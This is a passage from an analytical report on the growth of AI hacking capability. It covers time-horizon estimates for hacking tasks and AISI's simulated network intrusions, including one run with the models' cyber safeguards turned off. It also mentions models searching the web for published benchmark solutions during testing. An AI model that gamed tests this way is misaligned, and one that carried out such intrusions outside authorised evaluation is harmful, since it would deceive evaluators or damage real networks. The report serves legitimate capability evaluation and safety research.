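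Booz Allen's account is inconsistent, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence against the capture-the-flag scores. In the same paragraph, Booz Allen says that Anthropic's leading models did identify the flaw and that Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out the contradiction and suggests that the zeros reflect how the models were scored rather than the result of every attempt. Another difficulty is that eight of the 18 models in the overall table score zero for vulnerability research, even though that score is supposed to include the easy planted flaw. The Next Web also notes that Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting AI attacks, but that interest would give it little reason to understate what models can do.

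In Booz Allen's test, a near-perfect score on a planted flaw was probably weak evidence of whether a model would find a subtle real one. The result concerns one flaw in one library, so it can't be used to estimate how often models fail at this kind of work. It also went out of date quickly. In an update dated 28 October 2026, Booz Allen (2026) expanded its index to 30 models and reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a new high for identifying flaws in real-world software.

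Other evidence shows more directly that models can find real flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found zero-day weaknesses in both open-source and closed-source software with little human steering, and developed working exploits for many of them. With AI help, the security company Forescout found four zero-days in one open-source program, including one that its researchers had missed in an earlier manual analysis. In Forescout's tests a year earlier, 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit.

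Counts of published weaknesses are also rising, but they're harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that reports of high-severity and critical weaknesses from 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. This coincided with Anthropic's programme to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. The programme included up to $100 million in usage credits, so the rise may reflect how much searching was funded as well as how good the model was. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one low-severity weakness and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used.

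Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in developing exploits but perhaps a smaller one in discovering weaknesses, where earlier models were already strong. Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser supports the finding about exploits. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a formal version of the test with 250 attempts. The test was easier than attacking a real browser because Anthropic supplied crashes that pointed towards known flaws and left out some of the browser's protective layers. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models when Anthropic removed them.

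### From solved tasks to intrusions

Capture-the-flag results show that AI has reached the first step of the ladder, but the date depends on the reliability required. It is 2025 if a single success on an expert task is enough, and could be April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached a 73% success rate, if AI must succeed in most attempts. The strongest models can also do expert-level work on real, unfamiliar software at least some of the time, though the evidence for this is less clear-cut.

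The average also doesn't show whether a model fails at random or always fails the same tasks, which matters for longer attacks. A model with an independent 73% chance at each of three expert-level steps would complete all three 39% of the time, and retrying would help it a great deal. But a model could also score 73% by always solving about three quarters of the tasks and never solving the rest, in which case retrying wouldn't help.

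More importantly, the designer of an isolated task has already done part of an intruder's job. The agent knows which system to attack and that the system is vulnerable, and it knows it has finished when it finds the flag. In a network, it has to decide which machine is worth attacking, recognise dead ends and remember what it found hours earlier in case it becomes useful. CISA's team at the federal agency, for instance, fully controlled one part of the network before learning that it led nowhere, a mistake that isn't possible in a flag puzzle.

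Models that do very well on isolated tasks have done much worse when they had to link tasks together. Mythos Preview, which had a perfect score on Cybench, completed 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack scenarios from Irregular, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7%. The individual steps may also have been harder than Cybench tasks, so linking may not explain the whole gap.

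AISI's open-weight comparison partly avoids this problem because it ranks the same models on both isolated tasks and simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated attack. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it cannot tell whether the models stalled because a particular step was too hard or because they could not sustain a long plan.

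## How fast is the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete growing?

The two most thorough studies estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has recently been doubling every 4.7 and 5.7 months, respectively, and the newest models in both did better than the trend. Both studies used isolated tasks, so their results are evidence about the first step of the ladder, not about whole intrusions.

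METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced AI models, introduced the time-horizon method in March 2025. METR used mostly software tasks and relied on the same link that Zhang and colleagues had seen on Cybench between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it. A few months later, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to hacking in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*.

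### From success rates to a time horizon

The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, begins with people. Testers estimate how long a skilled human needs for each task, ideally by timing several of them. They run the model on the same tasks and record each success and failure. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length:

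P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and a sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t = H, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. The fit uses the values of H and a that make the recorded successes and failures most likely.

The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who have answered different questions. As Peters explains, each student has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. METR used the time a task takes humans as a stand-in for its difficulty. Because the curve uses the logarithm of that time, each doubling adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two.

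Suppose testers give an invented model 100 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths.

| Human time | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88 |
| 30 minutes | 73 |
| 1 hour | 50 |
| 2 hours | 27 |
| 4 hours | 12 |

The best-fitting curve has H = 60 minutes and a very close to 1. To get the horizon at a different success rate p, the testers rearrange the formula:

log₂ Hₚ = log₂ H − ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

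For 80% success, ln(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39, so the horizon is 1.39 halvings below 60 minutes, or about 23 minutes. If success fell only half as steeply with length (a = 0.5), a model with the same 60-minute horizon at 50% success would have an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes. Calculating one horizon from the other therefore requires knowing a.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model spends on them. Models usually work much faster than people, as RAND's agents did. A model with a three-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person could do in three hours. AISI points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

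### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T/d)

T is the number of months since the start of the series, H₀ is the horizon at the start, and d is the doubling time. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + T/d, with slope 1/d.

Suppose the invented model with the 60-minute horizon has two successors, released six and twelve months later, with horizons of 100 and 240 minutes. The best-fit straight line through the logarithms of the three horizons rises by two doublings in twelve months, so the doubling time d is six months. The middle model's horizon of 100 minutes is slightly below the line's value of 113 minutes. Real models also scatter around the trend, so a single release above or below it is weak evidence that the pace has changed.

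The doubling time can be right even if the horizons used to estimate it are all wrong by the same factor. For example, if the testers' human experts were all three times faster than ordinary professionals, correcting their times would triple every horizon without changing the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis of METR's data, supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

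Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more serious because they change the slope. They would arise, for example, if stronger experts had attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The assumption that every doubling is equally difficult is also doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming it. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A measured horizon could rise quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down even if underlying progress stayed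 steady. Fithian studied software tasks, and for hacking tasks the range of nearly equal difficulty may fall at different lengths or not exist.

### Six minutes in mid-2025

Peters combined five sets of tasks, because a curve covering models from 2019 to 2025 needs some tasks that the oldest models can do and some that the newest can't.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1–30 seconds | Very short command-line exercises, written by Peters |
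| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds–4 minutes | Turning plain English into commands |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds–10 minutes | Beginners' capture-the-flag tasks |
| NYUCTF | 50 | 2 minutes–6 hours | University competition tasks |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes–25 hours | Professional competition tasks |

Peters tested nine models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), and fitted the trend to the seven that had been state of the art. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of the one-hour horizon that METR had found on software tasks.

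Peters, a software engineer, described the work as a rough note written mainly for his own learning, and he was least confident in the human completion times. Only Cybench included recorded times, which were the first solve times from its competitions. He estimated the rest with help from an AI model, relying on it more for longer and more complex tasks, and used Cybench tasks as reference points for the other two capture-the-flag sets. The times for every task longer than four minutes therefore came from the fastest teams at large competitions or from estimates based on those teams' times. A task that such a team finished in ten minutes counts as a ten-minute task on Peters's scale, even if an ordinary professional would need an hour. In a discussion of the note, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

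Six minutes is less surprising when measured by those teams' solving times, since the 2024 models, working without guidance, solved no Cybench task that had taken the teams more than 11 minutes.

The models also had little room to recover from mistakes. Peters gave them one attempt per task, with at most 25 tool uses, or 15 on the beginners' tasks. He paid for the tests himself and would have liked to run more attempts with higher limits. With single attempts, a few lucky solutions could noticeably change a model's score, and Peters thought this was the most likely reason the small model o4-mini scored slightly higher than OpenAI's larger o3.

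Other errors could instead have made the horizon too long. Peters was nearly certain that many of the tasks had been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores. He also caught models searching the web for published solutions before he restricted their network access.

### Three hours in early 2026

In November 2025 Peters announced that he and Jack Payne were extending the study to fix its main weaknesses. All the longer tasks had come from hacking competitions, so they planned to add tasks based on vulnerabilities in real software. They also planned three to five attempts per task and time estimates from a security professional. Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the project grew into Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit AI safety group.

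According to the newsletter *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), Lyptus's 2026 study drew on seven benchmarks and produced a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. The 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two newest closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, were above both trend lines, with horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

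Progress explains only part of the rise from six minutes to about three hours. The best models in the two studies came out roughly eight months apart. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a six-minute horizon would have grown to only about 16 minutes in that time. The remaining factor of about twelve probably comes mostly from differences in the tasks, the human times and the limits on the models, although the 2026 models also did better than the trend. A line drawn from Peters's result to Lyptus's would give a doubling time of 1.6 months, which is far too short.

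The two studies' doubling times also disagree. For the period starting in 2019, Peters found a doubling time of five months and Lyptus found 9.8. Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months, which is closer to Peters's, covers a shorter period. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the start of the series. If horizons had doubled every five months until they reached six minutes in June 2025, GPT-2's would have been about 0.03 seconds in November 2019, far shorter than any task Peters used. Lyptus's series starts at 30 seconds for GPT-2, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

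GPT-2's exact horizon has almost no bearing on hacking. Peters assumed GPT-2 would solve none of the capture-the-flag tasks and didn't run it on them. Lyptus's figure for models since 2024 is more useful than its long-run figure because it comes from models that could at least attempt the longer tasks.

Even so, the horizons depend heavily on test conditions. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task for its main results. The Decoder reports that with ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase equals ten months of progress at the post-2024 rate.

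### AISI's trend, and two models above it

AISI uses its own collection of isolated tasks and requires 80% reliability. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over the years, it gives every model the same simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says this setup understates what the models can do.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The two rates match if success falls equally steeply with task length for every model, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering.

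A horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold. Both estimates are based on few models, so one unusual model could have distorted the trend. When AISI left out each model in turn to check for this, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check covers only the choice of models, so it would not reveal a mistake in the human completion times.

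Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then far above both of AISI's trends. AISI could not say exactly how far, because the logistic method estimates a model's horizon from the task length at which it starts to fail. Both models rarely failed AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well models build exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the index's trend, so its jump doesn't seem to be specific to AISI's tasks. However, the index can't be converted into hours of human work.

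In May 2026 AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one, and it described its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Both the method and the data justify this caution. The fit assumes exponential growth and estimates only its rate, so it will produce a doubling time even for a period in which the growth rate was rising or falling. AISI's estimate of the doubling time had also fallen by about two fifths in three months.

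A trend based on release dates can also miss improvements made between releases. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May than it had in April, and the newer version performed better. AISI concluded that a model can improve notably without a new release.

AISI's later cyber results have not extended the series. In July, AISI compared open-weight and closed models on its isolated tasks by success rate, without giving new horizons. On 2 December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the OpenAI models' success on AISI's hardest cyber range. Models have clearly kept improving since May, but neither result can be turned into a doubling time.

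### The trend in software tasks

METR's software series is longer than the hacking series and extends to November 2026. METR originally found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. AISI later used METR's results to calculate the doubling time at 80% reliability for models since late 2024. It was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than METR's estimate. But the two horizons come from different sets of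 tasks, so METR's trend estimate is the better guide to the current pace.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, models since 2019 | Hacking | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | Hacking | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
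| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, original estimate | Software | 50% | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's results, models since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Models released since late 2024 have improved at similar rates in hacking and software, with software slightly ahead. The gap between the horizons seems to have narrowed from about tenfold in mid-2025 to less than fourfold by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and 3.2 hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks. Much of the remaining gap may be due to the token limit, since GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours on hacking tasks with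 a larger budget. Models may never have been ten times worse at hacking than at programming. Peters suspected that a large part of the original gap arose because his human times came from fast teams, whereas METR had timed professional software developers.

### Why hacking might follow software, or not

Peters expected the two trends to be similar because the same things drive both, including larger models, better training methods and more computing power used for each answer. The skills also overlap, since attackers and software developers both have to read unfamiliar code and write and debug programs. Companies train their models heavily for programming, so hacking ability can improve even if nobody tries to improve it.

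Part of the resemblance may come from the tests, since capture-the-flag tasks and software benchmarks both pose self-contained problems and check the answers automatically. They could therefore show similar trends even if progress in real intrusions and real software projects differed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to its software tasks, stresses the need to define which kind of task a horizon represents. The published hacking horizons represent isolated technical problems with a known solution.

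Mythos Preview may be an early sign that AI's progress in hacking and in software can diverge. It was well above AISI's hacking trend, but adding it to METR's software results shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. A model could well advance more in exploits than in general programming. However, one added model can't move a fitted trend much, and even before Mythos Preview's release METR had relatively few tasks that the best models couldn't do, which makes a jump harder to measure. METR's faster estimate in November also suggests that progress in software has continued to speed up since.

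Hacking could fall behind where an attack is long and gives little feedback. Peters noted that a programmer who makes a mistake usually gets an error message and can fix it, while one wrong step can end a chain of exploits with no indication of what went wrong. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3 Codex provides some evidence for this. The model did well on individual tasks but completed none of CyScenarioBench's end-to-end attacks, and its performance fell when a task required prolonged coordination or well-timed decisions. Lyptus gave the same model a horizon of 3.1 hours on isolated tasks, so a horizon of several hours does not mean a model can complete a full attack. Later models have completed some of these scenarios, but the weakness may have delayed progress on intrusions relative to single tasks.

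Safeguards could also make the hacking and software trends diverge, at least for models the public can use, because developers have good reason to stop a released model from attacking networks but no comparable reason to stop it from writing ordinary software. Anthropic at first gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, but AISI still measured its hacking horizon. A hacking horizon may therefore describe a model that most attackers can't yet use, whereas METR's November estimate covers public models.

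The most important difference for the forecast is that nobody is working against the model in a software task. A bug will still be there an hour later, so a model can be slow or clumsy and still succeed. Sperisen and colleagues want future hacking tests to include defenders, and add that the results will depend on how skilled those defenders are. A time horizon has no obvious meaning in such a test, because an extra hour lets the attacker make more progress but also gives the defenders longer to find the attacker. The same intrusion might also take a red team a day against one organisation and fail against another.

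AISI does not calculate time horizons from its cyber ranges either. In May 2026 it had only two ranges, too few to fit a curve, so it reports how many steps of each simulated attack a model completes and how often the model completes the whole attack.

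## What have simulated company networks shown?

AI models now carry out whole intrusions on simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so on an undefended network, the second step of the ladder. In December it reported that two OpenAI models did so on a hardened network, the third step, although an error in the set-up made the attack easier than AISI had intended.

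### What a range adds to a puzzle

To reach the goal on a cyber range, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, each of which depends on what the previous one gained. An agent on a range needs the skills that capture-the-flag tasks test, and must also carry out a plan across many machines. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the company's set of simulated attacks, calls this ability *orchestration*. The agent has to keep track of which accounts it has taken over and which machines each account can access, and decide whether to explore its current machine further or move to another.

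Mistakes also matter more in a long attack because they have time to build up. For example, an agent may wrongly believe that it still controls a machine and base its next ten decisions on that belief. A short puzzle usually ends before such an error does much damage. The company Irregular records when models follow plans that lead nowhere, choose the wrong route or fail to fix problems they caused themselves.

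Irregular argues convincingly that tests of isolated tasks hide these failures. It concludes that such tests therefore underestimate the risk of real attacks. This doesn't follow, because a model that solves every task separately but cannot link them will look more dangerous on isolated tests than it is. For example, in Irregular's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 80% on isolated vulnerability research tasks but completed none of the simulated attacks.

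Long attacks can also involve far more text than a model can take in at once. An attempt at one of AISI's ranges can use up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, says that the scaffold compacted the record of earlier work so that long attempts could continue. An agent may therefore lose a detail that seemed useless early on but matters later.

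Testers can count either the attacks a model completes or the steps it gets through. Counting steps shows progress before any model has completed an attack, but the steps differ in difficulty, so a model that gets through half of them may have done much less than half the work.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates the network of a small company with weak security. The agent starts with access to the network and has to reach sensitive data in a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps.

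In April 2026 AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of the attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts. The three complete attempts account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one chance at each, a 30% completion rate would mean about 96% reliability per step, and failed attempts would end after about 12 steps on average. Its failed attempts got further than that, which suggests that the harder steps come later or that the model recovered from early mistakes by trying again.

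In May AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. With samples this small, the difference could be chance. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, they would have split at least this unevenly between the two versions about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed, which is better evidence that it was stronger.

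GPT-5.5 has two published scores on The Last Ones. Digital Watch gives AISI's first result as two completions in ten attempts, while AISI's May results give three in ten. AISI does not explain the change, which may come from new attempts or from rescoring old ones. Either way, a difference of one attempt means very little, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time is almost as likely to score three out of ten as two.

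GPT-5.5 looks about as capable as the first version of Mythos Preview when measured by steps completed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both averaged around 22 steps with 100 million tokens. The average is more informative than the number of full completions, two against three, because it also includes failed attempts.

All these scores probably understate what the models could do with more computing. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as its budget approached 100 million tokens, and expects it would have kept improving with more. Newer models gain the most from larger budgets. Comparisons with older models are less certain because AISI gave some of them, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, only five attempts at the full budget.

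AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it has access to them, which puts it on the second step of the ladder. The date for reaching that step is April 2026 if three successes in ten attempts are enough, or May if the model has to succeed in more than half. Both dates assume that the model starts inside the network, and the simulated network lacked the defensive software that real companies often have.

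### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which uses computers to operate physical equipment. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but models took longer to solve it than the 32-step range. Testers choose how finely to divide an attack, so a range with more steps isn't necessarily harder.

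The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of this network, and GPT-5.5 did not complete the attack either. The newer Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. By May 2026, one model could therefore sometimes get through an undefended office network and complete an attack on the industrial systems beyond it.

CISA's red team never found a path to the industrial devices in its three-month assessment, but that doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better than the professionals. CISA's team faced active defenders and had no guarantee that a route existed, whereas AISI had built a weak route into Cooling Tower for models to find.

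Neither range could measure much improvement beyond these results. In June, Sperisen and colleagues cited AISI's first Mythos Preview results as a sign that models might soon saturate ranges made of passive, vulnerable systems. AISI had reached a similar view in April and then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC.

### Zero Energy

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

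The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network in three separately administered parts, one for ordinary corporate work, one for managing the network and one for research. Its protections include:

- a single, central login system
- a separate workstation reserved for the most powerful administrator accounts
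- signed or encrypted traffic between machines
- endpoint protection, which is software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual computers

The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on its central login system. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

The most important change from the earlier ranges is that AISI did not plant a route to the goal in Zero Energy, and it followed many of the practices it would recommend to a real company. On The Last Ones, an agent that looked hard enough could count on finding a weakness the designers had left for it.

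According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released it. The model reached the goal in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, which took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. AISI also tested the older GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison, and it failed every time.

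The table gives the completions on all three AISI ranges. The human time is AISI's estimate.

| Range | Size | Human time | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps | about 20 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | 32 steps | about 20 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | 32 steps | about 20 hours | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
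| The Last Ones | 32 steps | about 20 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7 steps | – | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | 7 steps | – | GPT-5.5 | none |
| Cooling Tower | 7 steps | – | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | network in three parts | – | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | network in three parts | – | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
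| Zero Energy | network in three parts | – | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of high reliability on this network. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve attempts only about 5% of the time. But the attempts all had the same target, so they are much weaker evidence of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against twelve different companies.

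Both Astra models solved the range every time they finished an attempt, so completion rates no longer distinguish them, but GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and about 60% cheaper. Its running time of 15.4 hours cannot be compared with the 20 hours for The Last Ones, which is an estimate of human work on a different network.

The median attack cost $168, less than the $1,000 that RAND allows for a hobbyist's operation. The $168 covers only the use of the model, and a hobbyist would also need access to a version with its safeguards off. Even so, cost is probably not what keeps agents from matching a professional team on networks like this one.

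Zorz reports that the models did their own security research during the attempts, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out for Astra, but it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November.

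### How far the Zero Energy result goes

AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but an error in the range's network configuration let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network when they start with internal access, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The same distinction was central to CISA's test of the water utility.

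Nobody responded to the attacks either. Endpoint protection was running, but the simulated company had no security operations centre to watch for alerts and investigate them, and no AI system did that job. The median GPT-6.2 Astra attempt lasted 15.4 hours, whereas within 20 minutes the water utility's defenders had isolated all three computers that CISA's team had entered.

AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that isolate sensitive parts of the operating system, because they did not work well with the software that simulated the machines. The systems' most recent security updates were from before September 2026, so they were more than two months out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra was tested. A company with those protections on and the latest updates installed might have been harder to attack. But many real companies also take months to install updates, so the old updates don't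 make the range unrealistic.

The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, without cloud login services. AISI notes that this is unusual today, and the result is weak evidence about organisations that depend on cloud services. The range also had no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that build up in a working company. Their absence may have made the attack harder, because CISA's team relied largely on neglected security in its 2026 assessments. A larger network would have more weaknesses of this kind but would take longer to search.

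The agents only had to gain control of one part of the network, whereas CISA's teams also had to reach particular business systems and keep their access for weeks or months.

AISI also ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. Zorz adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could all improve on these results.

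SpecterOps has commercial ties to both AISI and OpenAI. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises ready-made ranges to AI testers and quotes AISI thanking the company for its work on earlier ranges. On 5 November, five days before the GPT-6.2 Astra tests began, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. AISI ran the tests and the NCSC reviewed the design, which limits how far this relationship could have affected the outcome.

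With these limits, the Zero Energy result puts the strongest models at the lower end of the third step, for a small network that they can reach from inside. AISI describes the result as a rapid advance since April, but its timing also depends on when the range was built. GPT-6 Astra may have had the necessary skill before AISI had a range that could test it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so the skill seems to have arrived somewhere between that model and GPT-6 Astra.

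### Irregular's ten scenarios

AISI's attempts at Zero Energy all had one target, whereas Irregular's CyScenarioBench uses several. Irregular identifies the decisions attackers faced in real incidents, then builds new networks where the agent faces similar decisions. It keeps these networks private so that models cannot have seen them in training. Some scenarios cover parts of a red team's job that AISI's ranges leave out, with simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive or monitoring tools that react to what it does.

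Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If Irregular gave each scenario the same number of attempts, the model succeeded about two times in three on those nine, which is still well short of its perfect record on Zero Energy.

The same two models went from no successes to complete success on Zero Energy, while their average on CyScenarioBench roughly doubled. Zero Energy is a single network with one level of difficulty, so a modest gain in skill can take a model from always failing to always succeeding. CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios of varying difficulty, so its average rises more gradually. It is therefore probably the better test for measuring how much the models improved, and Zero Energy for showing what they can now do.

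Results on Irregular's isolated tasks also help explain the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94% of attempts at isolated network attacks, and GPT-6 Astra in 100%. The score for finding and exploiting weaknesses rose from 85% to 100%. These gains are smaller than the rise from 27% to 59% on whole scenarios, but small gains in reliability can add up over a long chain of steps. The models scored almost the same on avoiding detection, at 51% and 52%, so better stealth probably contributed little to the improvement.

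Irregular wrote in its assessment that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI's assessment. Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, where it solved 86 of 226 challenges and none in the hardest category. A hardened network can contain individual products that are easier to attack than the ones Irregular tested, and Zero Energy lacked some protections and recent updates. Both "hardened" and the third step of the ladder therefore cover a wide range of difficulty.

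This ability is recent. In earlier results on CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex completed no scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 solved no scenarios, although its technical skill on limited tasks was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's. Irregular attributes the gap mainly to the model's difficulty sustaining long chains of dependent steps.

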